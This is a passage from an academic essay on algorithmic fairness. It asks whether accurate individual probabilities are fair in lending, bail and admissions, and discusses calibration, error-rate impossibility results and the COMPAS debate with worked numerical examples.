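The method still assumes that when two proposals' intervals don't overlap, the one with the higher interval is better. This can fail if a funder sets each interval to run from a proposal's lowest score to its highest. If all the reviewers distrust an unfamiliar research method to the same degree, their scores will agree closely and the interval will be narrow and too low. The proposal is then certain to lose to any proposal whose interval lies above its own, because shared prejudice narrows the interval just as knowledge would. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that funders could draw on controlled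 experiments that measure the typical size of such prejudices when setting intervals. This would help to the extent that the experiments resemble the panel in question.

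## Why would accurate probabilities be fair?

So far, the starting point has been that people with more merit have a stronger claim, and the difficulty has been identifying them. The merit-based view adds that a bank treats an applicant unfairly if it relies on a score that differs from her true probability of repaying. The main arguments for this appeal to equal treatment of equal risks, people's qualifications, and the idea that scores should differ by as much as the true rates do. Each supports part of the view, but none justifies requiring individual calibration.

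### One cut-off for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a decision-maker should treat people of similar risk similarly, whatever group they belong to. A bank should estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as it can and then apply the same cut-off to everybody. In terms of lending, their argument comes to this:

Premise 1: The bank should make a loan when the expected benefits exceed the expected costs.

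Premise 2: A repaid loan brings the same benefit, and a default the same loss, whoever the applicant is.

Premise 3: The bank knows each applicant's true probability of repaying.

Conclusion: The bank should lend to everyone whose p\* is above a certain level, and that level is the same for everyone.

To find the level, call the benefit g and the loss l. The expected value of lending is

p\*(x) · g − (1 − p\*(x)) · l,

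which is positive when

p\*(x) > l / (g + l).

If a default costs three times as much as a repaid loan brings in, the cut-off is a 75 per cent chance of repayment. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same calculation for defendants awaiting trial. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court should detain defendants who have at least a 50 per cent chance of committing one.

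A bank loses money if it turns down a woman with a 0.9 probability of repaying and lends to a man with a 0.8 probability. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, a term that goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1950s. Becker meant it to cover ignorance of people's true abilities as well as prejudice, so a bank can discriminate in this sense just by having inaccurate scores. American employment law has a similar test. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that promoted only workers with a high school diploma. The requirement shut out many black employees and had little to do with job performance.

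Accurate scores sometimes depend on a protected attribute such as gender. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, does not account for gender. In Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 per cent of the time. Women who scored seven were about as likely to reoffend as men who scored five. A court that detained everyone above a fixed score would therefore hold some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women to avoid this.

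A bank can also go wrong by ignoring information it could easily get. If it scores people by neighbourhood alone, it can refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas and still claim to treat people with equal scores equally. Premise 3 therefore has to mean that the bank makes good use of the information it could have about each person.

Even with all three premises, the conclusion requires less than individual calibration, because the bank only has to place each applicant on the right side of the cut-off. In the pool of a hundred applicants with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, scores of 1 and 0 would produce the same loans as the correct scores. The case for full accuracy is stronger when many lenders with different cut-offs share one score, since an error that doesn't change one lender's decision may lead another to reject the applicant.

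Premise 2 is the weakest of the three. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves point out that detaining black defendants may harm society more than detaining white ones, and that a diverse student body may benefit all the students. A lender may also have too little capital for everyone who qualifies. Suppose a repaid loan does twice as much good when the borrower has no savings. Doubling g lowers her cut-off from 0.75 to 0.6, so at p\* = 0.7 she should get a loan and an applicant with savings should not. The bank still needs accurate probabilities to decide who should get a loan. But two people with the same probability no longer have the same claim to one, so the argument supports accuracy better than it supports treating p\* as merit.

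### Qualified, deserving or likely to succeed

A rejected applicant with a p\* of 0.9 would probably not complain about expected value. She would say that she was qualified and that the bank owed her better. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, finds this thought in the work that introduced individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues worried that a model could equalise acceptance rates between groups by picking some people at random, and so deny better-qualified people an outcome they deserved. As an argument for the merit-based view, it needs two premises:

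Premise 1: Decision-makers should treat people according to their qualifications.

Premise 2: A person's qualification for something is her true probability of succeeding at it.

Conclusion: Decision-makers should treat people according to their true probabilities.

Premise 1 is attractive, but premise 2 conflates several things that can differ. A person's qualifications are what she can do now. What she deserves depends on what she has done, such as how hard she has worked. Her predicted performance is what will probably happen, which depends on her surroundings as well as on her.

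Binns gives the example of two college applicants with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in her second language. Her score may understate her ability, in which case she is better qualified and an accurate model should give her a higher probability of success. If she instead only worked harder to reach the same level, she is arguably more deserving but no more likely to succeed than the other applicant.

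Expensive tutoring can have the opposite effect. If it improves a student's skills, it raises both her qualifications and her p\*, but she owes the improvement to her parents' money. Luck egalitarians, who think inequalities that come from brute luck are unjust, would say this advantage shouldn't win her a place. They disagree among themselves about natural talent, which nobody earns either. So even a perfect measure of ability wouldn't settle what people deserve.

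*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes a harder case for the merit-based view. A university wants students who will graduate with good grades and find jobs. Racism on campus and among employers holds its black students back, so a model that prefers white applicants to black applicants with otherwise identical records is highly accurate. The label is not biased, because the black students really do have less success. Even if every score equals p\*, the black applicants are as able as the white ones, and their lower probabilities reflect how others will treat them. Defining merit as p\* therefore implies that a university can reduce people's merit by mistreating them.

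One could respond by replacing p\* with the probability the applicant would have in a fairer world, as Bothmann and colleagues do for protected attributes. This gives a much better answer in Fleisher's case, but anyone who responds this way concedes that the university owed its applicants something other than their actual probabilities.

How much this matters depends on the decision. For a loan, it may be enough that the borrower will probably repay it, since a loan isn't a prize. Insurers defend premiums that match expected costs on similar grounds, and call them actuarially fair. Premise 2 is much less plausible for criminal punishment, which should depend on what someone did.

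### Who decides what counts as merit

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object to merit more generally. They argue that the leading definitions of fairness legitimise any inequality that "merit" justifies, consider only how people fare within the algorithm, and compare groups while ignoring inequality within them. The first two objections apply to individual calibration, but the third doesn't, because individual calibration holds the score of every member of every group to the same standard.

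In their model, a decision-maker chooses whom to treat. Each treatment costs c and brings a return M, and the decision-maker wants to maximise

E[ W · (M − c) ],

where W is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for the rest. A person's merit is M, which is simply what the decision-maker gains from treating her. Banks count repayment as merit because repayment is how they make money.

A bank can use accurate probabilities without considering the applicant's interests. Suppose, as before, that the bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so its cut-off is 0.75. Suppose also that a borrower gains 2 if she repays and loses 1 through fees and damaged credit if she defaults. Counting both parties, the gain is 3 and the loss is 4, so the cut-off falls to 4/7, or about 0.57. An applicant with a p\* of 0.6, scored exactly right, gets a loan under this cut-off but not under the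 bank's own. In slides with the same title as the paper, Abebe and Kasy (2021) ask who has the power to pick an algorithm's objective, and making the scores more accurate doesn't help answer that question.

Fleisher makes the same charge about inequality, arguing that oppression affects how merit is distributed in real societies, so a method that rewards merit will probably reproduce the biases that fair algorithms should reduce. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues find that selecting by merit can sustain inequality even with no history of oppression (*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, 2026). In their model, two identical groups compete for places at a college. The college always admits more able applicants first, and equally able applicants from either group have the same chance. Those who attend are more likely to be able afterwards, and the process repeats with the next generation.

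If college benefits both groups equally, gaps between them open by chance and eventually close. But if the group that happens to be ahead gets even a slight extra boost, for example from better connections, a gap that began by chance can become permanent. The main model has only two kinds of people, able and less able, but simulations with a continuous scale of merit showed the same pattern. The college already measures merit perfectly, so better measurement would not prevent a permanent gap.

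A defender of merit can reply that the college never treated any applicant unfairly, and that inequality needs a different remedy, perhaps more college places. That may be right, but the defender still accepts Kasy and Abebe's point that decisions can be fair in this sense while inequality becomes entrenched. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and says that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people.

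This objection weakens the case for merit more than the case for accuracy. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) draws on Kasy and Abebe's framework and considers a decision-maker whose objective is to reduce inequality. A lender with that objective would still want to know who is likely to repay, because defaulting on a loan can leave a poor borrower worse off. But the lender would not treat a borrower's probability of repayment as a measure of what she is owed.

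### Matching differences in scores to differences in rates

Perhaps fairness doesn't require us to say what anybody deserves, only that a difference in treatment should correspond to a real difference between people. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, develops this idea for groups. Under base rate tracking, the difference between two groups' average scores must equal the difference between their base rates:

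average score of G − average score of H = base rate of G − base rate of H.

The model exaggerates a real difference if the scores differ by more than this, and understates it if they differ by less. Eva thinks we have equally good reasons to forbid each. He says it would be plainly unfair to give women and men similar risk scores if women reoffended much less often.

Base rate tracking is easy to satisfy. In the earlier pool, we expect 78 per cent of the women and 42 per cent of the men to repay. Scoring every woman 0.78 and every man 0.42 passes the test, even though ten of the men have a true probability of 0.9. Eva discusses a similar case where somebody swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified member of one group, which leaves the group's average unchanged. He accepts that this is unfair to the well-qualified person, and argues that further group tests, such as calibration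 within groups, would reveal the problem if it happened to many people.

The corresponding rule for individuals would catch even a single swap. Eva calls it the strong Lipschitz condition: the distance between two people's scores must equal the distance between the people themselves. If we measure the distance between people by their true probabilities, and also require the higher score to go to the person with the higher probability, the rule becomes

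f(x) − f(x′) = p\*(x) − p\*(x′) for every pair of people.

Requiring differences between scores to match differences between true probabilities is very close to requiring individual calibration. The differences match exactly when every score is off by the same amount, so that f(x) = p\*(x) + c for some constant c. If the scores are also right on average, c must be zero and every score is correct. Individual calibration is therefore equivalent to having the right differences and the right average, and Eva's idea supports only the requirement about differences. If applicants with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 receive scores of 0.7 and 0.1, the difference of 0.6 is correct, but with a cut-off of 0.75 neither gets a loan.

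Eva prefers the group version. Groups have base rates, which give a natural way to measure how similar two groups are, but an individual has no such internal structure. To measure how similar two people are, we would need a second predictive model, and then we would have to ask whether that model was fair. Equally accurate models might also disagree, and there is a right answer for the individual version to match only if each person has a true probability.

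The objection about inequality applies here too, because discrimination may have caused a group's high default rate. Eva leaves open whether it is then unfair to give the group's members higher risk scores. He points out that one can consistently defend the scores and still want the bank to favour the disadvantaged group when it lends. This position is reasonable, but it means that a bank could use fair scores and still lend unfairly.

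### Can one wrong score be unfair?

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, deny that an inaccurate score is unfair in itself. They imagine a student who is rejected by one university but graduates with distinction from a similar one. Her success may show that the first university misjudged her. But they think she needs a comparison, such as a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades, to make a convincing case that it treated her unfairly.

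They turn this into a formal condition on any definition of fairness. If only one set of features ever occurs in the population, as when there is just one applicant, every possible decision about her must count as fair, because there is nobody to compare her with. For individual fairness, they also require that whenever a model is unfair, a small set of people and the decisions about them are enough to prove it. This set always contains at least two people, because under the first condition a lone person can never be treated unfairly.

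Individual calibration fails the one-person condition. If the only applicant has a p\* of 0.9 and the bank scores her 0.3, the model is not individually calibrated. Allowing a small error or a few exceptions doesn't change this, because the error is large and she is the whole population. Individual calibration is therefore a measure of accuracy, not fairness, by the standard of Ben-David and colleagues. The rule against preferring a less qualified person to a more qualified one does count as a fairness notion by that standard, because violating it takes two people.

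But most of individual calibration is still comparative, because it requires correct differences between every two people plus a correct average. The requirement on differences meets the one-person condition, since a lone applicant forms no pairs, and any violation of it involves two identifiable people. If both halves of the pool get a score of 0.6, a stronger applicant can complain that the bank gave a weaker one the same score. Only the constant c is purely a matter of accuracy. The objection therefore removes only c from the merit-based view, though if a bank uses a fixed cut-off, c can determine whether anyone gets a loan.

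Fleisher had already argued that a system can treat people unfairly even when it treats them all alike. In one of his examples, an admissions system recommends rejecting every applicant. In another, the makers of a tool for predicting reoffending ensure that similar people get similar risk scores, then raise every score by the same large amount. The increase disadvantages nobody relative to anyone else, but Fleisher thinks each person could rightly complain of unfairness. If he is right, c matters to fairness too.

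Ben-David and colleagues describe what is wrong in such cases as a matter of non-comparative justice, which concerns whether a decision about one person is correct, regardless of decisions about others. They cite the philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1974 paper on the subject. They also say that they use "fairness" in a narrow sense, so the dispute is partly about what the word means. Fleisher replies that fairness and justice can't easily be separated, and that a definition of fairness that allows clearly impermissible decisions is not much use to people trying to make machine learning more ethical.

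Comparative rules can also be satisfied by harming one person without helping anyone else, which gives Fleisher some support. Ben-David and colleagues describe a group of similar people of whom only one gets a favourable decision. The easiest way to satisfy a comparative rule is to reject her too. Individual calibration doesn't allow the equivalent remedy for scores, which would be to lower a correct high score to match other people's incorrect low ones.

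Fleisher's examples don't show that every inaccuracy is unfair, however. The people who raise the risk scores do so for no reason, and he stresses that the change is arbitrary and unjustified. A bank that studies an applicant's file carefully and gives her 0.8 instead of 0.9 has made a mistake, but not an arbitrary one. The examples support a duty not to misjudge people carelessly or without justification. The merit-based view needs a much stronger duty to get the probability right, and it isn't clear how anyone could have such a duty when p\* is unknown.

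### Judging someone by how other people behaved

However accurate the scores are, a person may also feel that a statistical model fails to treat her as an individual, because it judges her by what happened to other people with similar records. Binns connects this complaint with Aristotle's remark that some things cannot be judged rightly in general terms. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls the corresponding ideal particularised justice, in which an official considers each case on its own, without relying on rules drawn from similar cases.

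Binns argues that individual fairness does not meet this ideal. Everyone with the same features still gets the same prediction, so the model is still generalising about a group, even if the group is very small. In the COMPAS figures, for example, a tool that takes gender into account gives a man a higher risk score than a woman with the same criminal record, because other men reoffended more often. Using gender makes the scores more accurate, but it also gives him more reason to complain.

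The merit-based view supports an applicant who complains that the bank ignored relevant information. Suppose an applicant's true probability of repaying is 0.9, but the bank deleted her good payment record and gave her a score of 0.6. She wants the bank to consider her record, and doing so would make her score more accurate. A human reviewer who can consider unusual circumstances may help for the same reason.

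But if she objects to any judgement based on other people's behaviour, it is hard to see how a lender could satisfy her. Her clean record predicts repayment only because other people with clean records have usually repaid. A loan officer who interviews her for an hour also relies on what he has learned from earlier borrowers. The complaint is stronger when a decision is supposed to respond to something a person has already done, because a court can establish that without predicting anything.

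### What people say is fair

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena, Huang and colleagues asked Americans how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants who had each requested the full amount. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the two rates. Participants rated the fairness of each option from 1 to 9. Each participant saw one of four pairs of repayment rates: 55 and 50 per cent, 70 and 40, 90 and 10, or 100 and 20.

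In the first study, 200 people who knew only these rates about the applicants rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal split for every pair. They also preferred it to giving everything to the stronger applicant for the two closer pairs, but not clearly for the other two. In a second study, 1,800 new participants were told that one applicant was white and the other black. They rated the proportional split above giving everything to one person in every case, and above the equal split in every case except 55 against 50.

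Race made a difference when people compared the other two options.

| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Fairer option when the white applicant has the higher rate | Fairer option when the black applicant has the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,200 and $23,800 | equal split | equal split |
| 70% and 40% | $31,800 and $18,200 | equal split | no clear difference |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | no clear difference | everything to the stronger |
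| 100% and 20% | $41,700 and $8,300 | no clear difference | everything to the stronger |

Saxena and colleagues take this as some support for affirmative action. It also counts against the idea that only repayment rates should matter, since people judged the same rates differently depending on who had them.

The popularity of the proportional split suggests that people, like Eva, would rather have treatment track differences in repayment than depend on a single cut-off. A bank with a cut-off of 0.75 would give nothing to an applicant who repays 20 per cent of the time, yet the larger sample thought it fairer to give him about $8,300 than nothing. But money is easy to divide, and people might answer differently about hiring or imprisonment. The survey also gave participants the repayment rates, so it couldn't show what they thought of inaccurate scores. And "individual loan repayment rate"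 could mean a person's past record or a forecast, so those who favoured the stronger applicant may have been rewarding good conduct.

For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people connected with a Danish recruitment agency: ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and five company representatives. The agency uses an algorithm to suggest candidates from a database of more than 160,000 CVs. When asked to describe fairness in hiring in their own words, most people began with qualifications. They said anyone who met the job's requirements should have the same chance, regardless of age, gender or origin.

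This is weaker than the merit-based view, because it treats people as either qualified or not and doesn't say the best-qualified person should come first. People also disagreed about what counts as a qualification. One sales employee included personality, and another included fitting in with the company's culture.

Their answers changed when they considered hypothetical lists of candidates. The interviewers described a search for an IT manager in which all the top results were men, and later asked how to check whether a list of 20 qualified candidates was fair. Many people now wanted to compare the share of women or older people on the list with their share among all the qualified candidates available. They still cared about qualifications, since they were comparing groups of qualified people, but they no longer thought qualifications were enough. The interviewers may have caused some of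 this shift, because by then they had read out their own definition of fairness, which was about differences between groups.

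## Can perfectly accurate probabilities fail group fairness tests?

The Danish interviewees applied a group test of fairness when they compared the share of women on a list with women's share of the qualified candidates. Many group tests compare how often a model makes mistakes in each group. A model can give every person exactly the right probability and still fail these tests.

### Two groups and one cut-off

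Suppose a court wants to know which defendants will reoffend, so Y = 1 is now the bad outcome. Group A has 80 people with a true probability of 0.8 and 20 with a true probability of 0.2. Group B has 20 people at 0.8 and 80 at 0.2. The model's score for each person is exactly p\*, and the court flags everyone who scores above 0.5 as high risk. If outcomes match the probabilities exactly, the results are as follows.

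| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffend | 64 | 16 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 16 | 4 |
| Not flagged, but reoffend | 4 | 16 |
| Not flagged, and do not reoffend | 16 | 64 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (share flagged among those who do not reoffend) | 16/32 = 50% | 4/68 = 5.9% |
| False negative rate (share not flagged among those who reoffend) | 4/68 = 5.9% | 16/32 = 50% |

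The scores are calibrated in both groups, since 80 per cent of the people with a score of 0.8 and 20 per cent of those with a score of 0.2 reoffend in each. But among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are over eight times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

The court treats people with the same p\* alike. The gap arises because the groups have different mixes of true probabilities. Of the 32 people in group A who don't reoffend, half had a true probability of 0.8, compared with only four of the 68 in group B.

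The court could close the gap in false positive rates by using different rules for the two groups. It could flag only about nine of the 80 people at 0.8 in group A, while still flagging all 20 in group B. Or it could flag nearly half of the people at 0.2 in group B and none of those in group A. Either way, the court would treat people with the same true probability differently because of their group, which the argument for a single cut-off rules out.

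The same problem arises when there are more than two kinds of people. Procaccia and de Raaij imagine perfectly accurate credit scores and a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 75 per cent chance of repaying. In one group the chances of repayment are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in the other between 0.5 and 1. Of the people who would have repaid, the bank turns away about 56 per cent in the first group and about 42 per cent in the second.

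### Why the tests conflict

This conflict became well known through the COMPAS risk scores. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly labelled 44.9 per cent of black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0 per cent of black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants as lower risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found support for both sides in data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County. The scores were approximately calibrated by race, but black and white defendants had different error rates across the range of cut-offs.

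She explained the pattern with one equation. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV, the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the label. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation comes from counting the flagged people in two ways. Flagged people with the label make up a share p(1 − FNR) of the group, and flagged people without it make up a share (1 − p)FPR. The ratio of the first share to the second must also equal PPV/(1 − PPV), and rearranging gives the equation. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so with equal PPVs and false negative rates, the false positive rate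 would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the label get the same average score in both groups.
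- People who don't have the label get the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions are called balance. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the outcome is perfectly predictable, meaning every p\* is 0 or 1. A score can approximately meet them only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

The proof takes a few lines. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the label and y the average score of those with it. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to b, so

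(1 − b)x + by = b, or (1 − b)x = b(1 − y).

In the example above, b is 0.68 for group A and 0.32 for group B. If x and y were the same in both groups, we would need 0.32x = 0.68(1 − y) and 0.68x = 0.32(1 − y). Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the model has the true probability for every record, and that a person's group adds no predictive information beyond the record. The conflict therefore doesn't come from poor data or a bad algorithm, and anyone who wants individual calibration has to accept unbalanced scores whenever base rates differ and outcomes are uncertain.

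*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) relaxes full balance. It keeps calibration within groups but equalises only one kind of error, for example by giving people without the label the same average score in both groups. The paper proves that, when this is possible, no method does better than replacing the scores of some randomly chosen members of the group with the lower error with that group's average score.

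This remedy can make many individual scores inaccurate. Suppose the two groups were more alike, with 60 people at 0.8 in group A and 40 in group B, and everyone else at 0.2. People who don't reoffend then have an average score of 0.36 in A and 0.29 in B. To equalise these averages, the court would have to replace the correct scores of about half of group B with the group's average of 0.44. In the original example, the remedy couldn't equalise them at all, because even if everyone in group B got the group's average of 0.32, that would still be below the 0.5 that non-reoffenders average in group A.

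In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) weaken calibration to a condition they call Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. This doesn't help the merit-based view, because scores that equal each person's true probability, p\*, are fully calibrated, so the conflict between calibration and equal error rates remains.

### Rainy cities and labelled coins

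Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think that even the true probabilities are unlikely to be balanced. They give the example of two cities, one with an 80 per cent chance of rain each day and the other with a 20 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts rain whenever the chance is above 50 per cent will predict it every day in the rainy city and never in the dry one. The false positive rate is therefore 100 per cent in the rainy city and 0 per cent in the dry one, although the forecaster is right on eight days out of ten in each. For this reason, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues choose to strengthen calibration rather than enforce balance, though they accept that equal error rates are a good aim in some contexts.

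The cities have different base rates, but accurate scores can fail fairness tests even when base rates are equal. Hedden (2021) shows this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He imagines that everyone receives a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each person's label, reports that number as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

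Room A happens to have 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. In each room we expect ten of the 20 coins to land heads. If the coins at each label land heads at exactly that rate, the false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, and the false negative rates are 10 and 40 per cent. When the algorithm predicts heads, it is right 75 per cent of the time in room A and 60 per cent in room B. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria that compare groups, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups.

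The rooms differ because the coins in room A are further from 0.5 and so easier to predict. When every score equals p\*, the average score among people with the label is

(average of p\*²) / (average of p\*).

This comes to 0.6875 in room A and 0.52 in room B. Equal base rates make the denominator the same in both rooms, but the numerator also depends on how spread out the probabilities are. Kleinberg and colleagues' exception for equal base rates therefore guarantees that some score passes all three of their tests, but not that the true probabilities do. Here, a score of 0.5 for everybody would pass, even though nobody in either room has a true probability of 0.5.

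Hedden infers that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness, because an algorithm that reads the number off a coin seems perfectly fair and can still violate them. By unfairness he means unfairness to individuals because of their group, and he is judging predictions rather than the decisions people base on them.

He is more cautious about calibration. His example gives no positive argument for it, and he thinks it is probably not sufficient for fairness. He also suggests that fairness may require only that a given score corresponds to the same frequency of heads in each room. Whether that frequency matches the score would then be a question of accuracy.

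### Are people relevantly like coins?

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, object that fairness might require a criterion to hold between socially salient groups, such as races, but not between arbitrary ones, such as people in different rooms, who have never suffered discrimination for being in one room or the other. This is logically correct. But if groups A and B in the court example were races, and the scores and flags stayed the same, anyone who thought the model had become unfair would have to explain what changed. The obvious answer is that past injustice may have given group A its higher probabilities. Hedden would reply that the unfairness then lies in society or in how the court uses the scores, and that changing the predictions may not be the best remedy.

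In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) point to another difference between coins and people. One can find a coin's chance of heads by tossing that coin many times, but a defendant's probability has to come from what other people did. They think it is wrong to judge a person by other people's behaviour unless there is a stronger reason to do so. An insurer respects a driver as an individual if it bases her premium on her own driving record, but not if it uses the accidents of other people her age. If a court needs a special justification for using data about other people, part of that justification may be that the court's errors harm each group in proportion. One of the criteria Hedden rejects might express this, though Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which.

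*Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, by Fleisher, replies that if a factory makes each run of coins with the same bias, the labels can come from tosses of other coins in the run, and the example works as before. This doesn't fully answer Viganò and colleagues, who accept that judging coins by other coins is harmless and object only to judging people this way. Hedden's own paper contains a better answer. It considers real people, any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and any perfectly calibrated algorithm, and assigns the people at random to two rooms. Even though the algorithm may have learned from other people's data, its error rates can differ between the rooms without giving anyone a complaint based on which room they are in. This doesn't answer Loi and colleagues, since the rooms still have no social meaning.

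Loi and colleagues also give an example in which equal predictive values look plainly insufficient. A teacher grades papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students as either A or B. In both groups, two thirds of the papers given each grade deserve that grade. But the teacher gives an A to only three Buddhist students and to 300 Muslim students. Among the papers that deserve an A, only two of the 102 by Buddhist students get one, compared with 200 of the 201 by Muslim students.

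Their principle is that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same prospects, regardless of group. If the quality of a paper justifies its grade, equally good papers should have equal chances of an A, and the teacher has been unfair. If p\* justifies the decision, people with the same p\* should have equal chances, and the court with groups A and B passes. The dispute over error rates therefore depends partly on whether merit is the fact being predicted or its probability. Treating merit as the fact is more natural for exam papers, because their quality is already fixed and the teacher can learn more about it by rereading them. A bank cannot check in the same way whether a loan will be repaid.

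Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, uses a hiring example to question whether calibration is necessary. Because of past sexism, 180 of 500 male applicants are qualified but only 20 of 500 female applicants are. A hiring committee ignores gender and judges each applicant correctly 90 per cent of the time, so its error rates are the same for men and women. But of the 194 men it considers qualified, 162 (84 per cent) are, compared with 18 of the 66 women (27 per cent).

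The committee's verdict means different things for men and women, so it fails calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen still thinks most people would see no unfair bias, and he doubts that the committee should favour the men to correct for the difference, though he admits that his argument is inconclusive. If the employer knew only the verdict and the applicant's gender, individual calibration would require a score of 0.84 for a man with a favourable verdict and 0.27 for a woman with the same verdict. The employer could reasonably want to know more about both applicants before treating either number as merit.

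Fleisher gives another example against calibration. A city gives every house the maximum score for lead paint because removing the paint costs little and missing it could poison children. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score corresponds to different risks for different groups, but nobody has reason to complain. A defender of accurate probabilities could reply that the score reflects a decision to treat every house rather than a prediction, and that the city could make the same decision while accurately estimating each house's risk.

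### Accuracy and the total amount of unfairness

The impossibility theorems show that scores can't meet every condition, but not how far they must miss. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an equation for this. It applies to any score for a yes-or-no label that is calibrated over the population as a whole:

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)].

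Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences between the groups' average scores, calculated separately for people with and without the label. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences between the groups' outcomes at each score. The weights are larger where there are many people and both groups are well represented. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (Y − score)². The bracket measures how much more common group A is among people with the label than among those without it.

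In the court example the bracket is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Three ways of scoring the 200 defendants give these totals.

| Scores | MSE | Imbalance | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.058 |
| Group averages, 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B | 0.218 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.250 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

No score based on the same records has a lower mean squared error than p\*. So among scores that are calibrated overall, the true probabilities give the smallest total of miscalibration and imbalance. This helps the merit-based view because it shows that accuracy doesn't simply trade off against fairness. Making scores less accurate to equalise their averages increases miscalibration more than it reduces imbalance.

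Elzayn and Goldin tested this on COMPAS and other datasets. When they gave their models more features, the models became more accurate and total unfairness fell. Standard methods for reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and they raised the total.

But the total doesn't measure a model's overall unfairness. Its weights come from the algebra, and someone who thinks imbalance is much worse than miscalibration could still prefer a score of 0.5 for everyone. The terms can also be positive or negative, so a bias against group A at one score can cancel a bias in its favour at another. Elzayn and Goldin call the identity descriptive and leave the moral choice open. The identity takes this simple form only for yes-or-no labels. For numerical outcomes, they construct an imperfect score that is both balanced and calibrated within groups even though the groups' average outcomes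 differ.

### What a gap in error rates is evidence of

Correct scores can produce a large gap in error rates, so the gap alone doesn't show that anyone's score is wrong, though it may be a reason to look further. Hedden allows that violating one of the criteria he rejects can be some evidence of unfairness. Fleisher builds his account on this idea, treating group criteria as evidence whose weight depends on what else we know, such as how the groups differ and what the scores are for. For instance, if two groups have similar true probabilities, a large gap in error rates is hard to explain unless something is wrong with the scores.

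Passing a group test is also weak evidence, since the group averages in the table are calibrated in both groups but wrong for every person, as with the loan applicants.

Even together, error rates and calibration don't show whether each person's score is accurate. Suppose that the 80 people in group A with a score of 0.8 consist of 40 with a true probability of 0.95 and 40 with 0.65, and that the court could distinguish them using their records. We would still expect 64 of the 80 to reoffend, so every number in the court's table would stay the same. But all 80 scores would be off by 0.15, and a court that detained everyone with a score above 0.75 would detain 40 people whose true probability was below that cut-off.

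## Does one person have a true probability?

In the court example, 80 defendants with a score of 0.8 turned out to be 40 people at 0.95 and 40 at 0.65. Those two numbers may not be the true probabilities either, because a closer look at the records might split the 40 people at 0.95 again, and it isn't obvious where the splitting should stop.

Suppose a florist applies for a loan. Her p\*(x) is the share of people with the same recorded details who repay, so it depends on which details the bank records.

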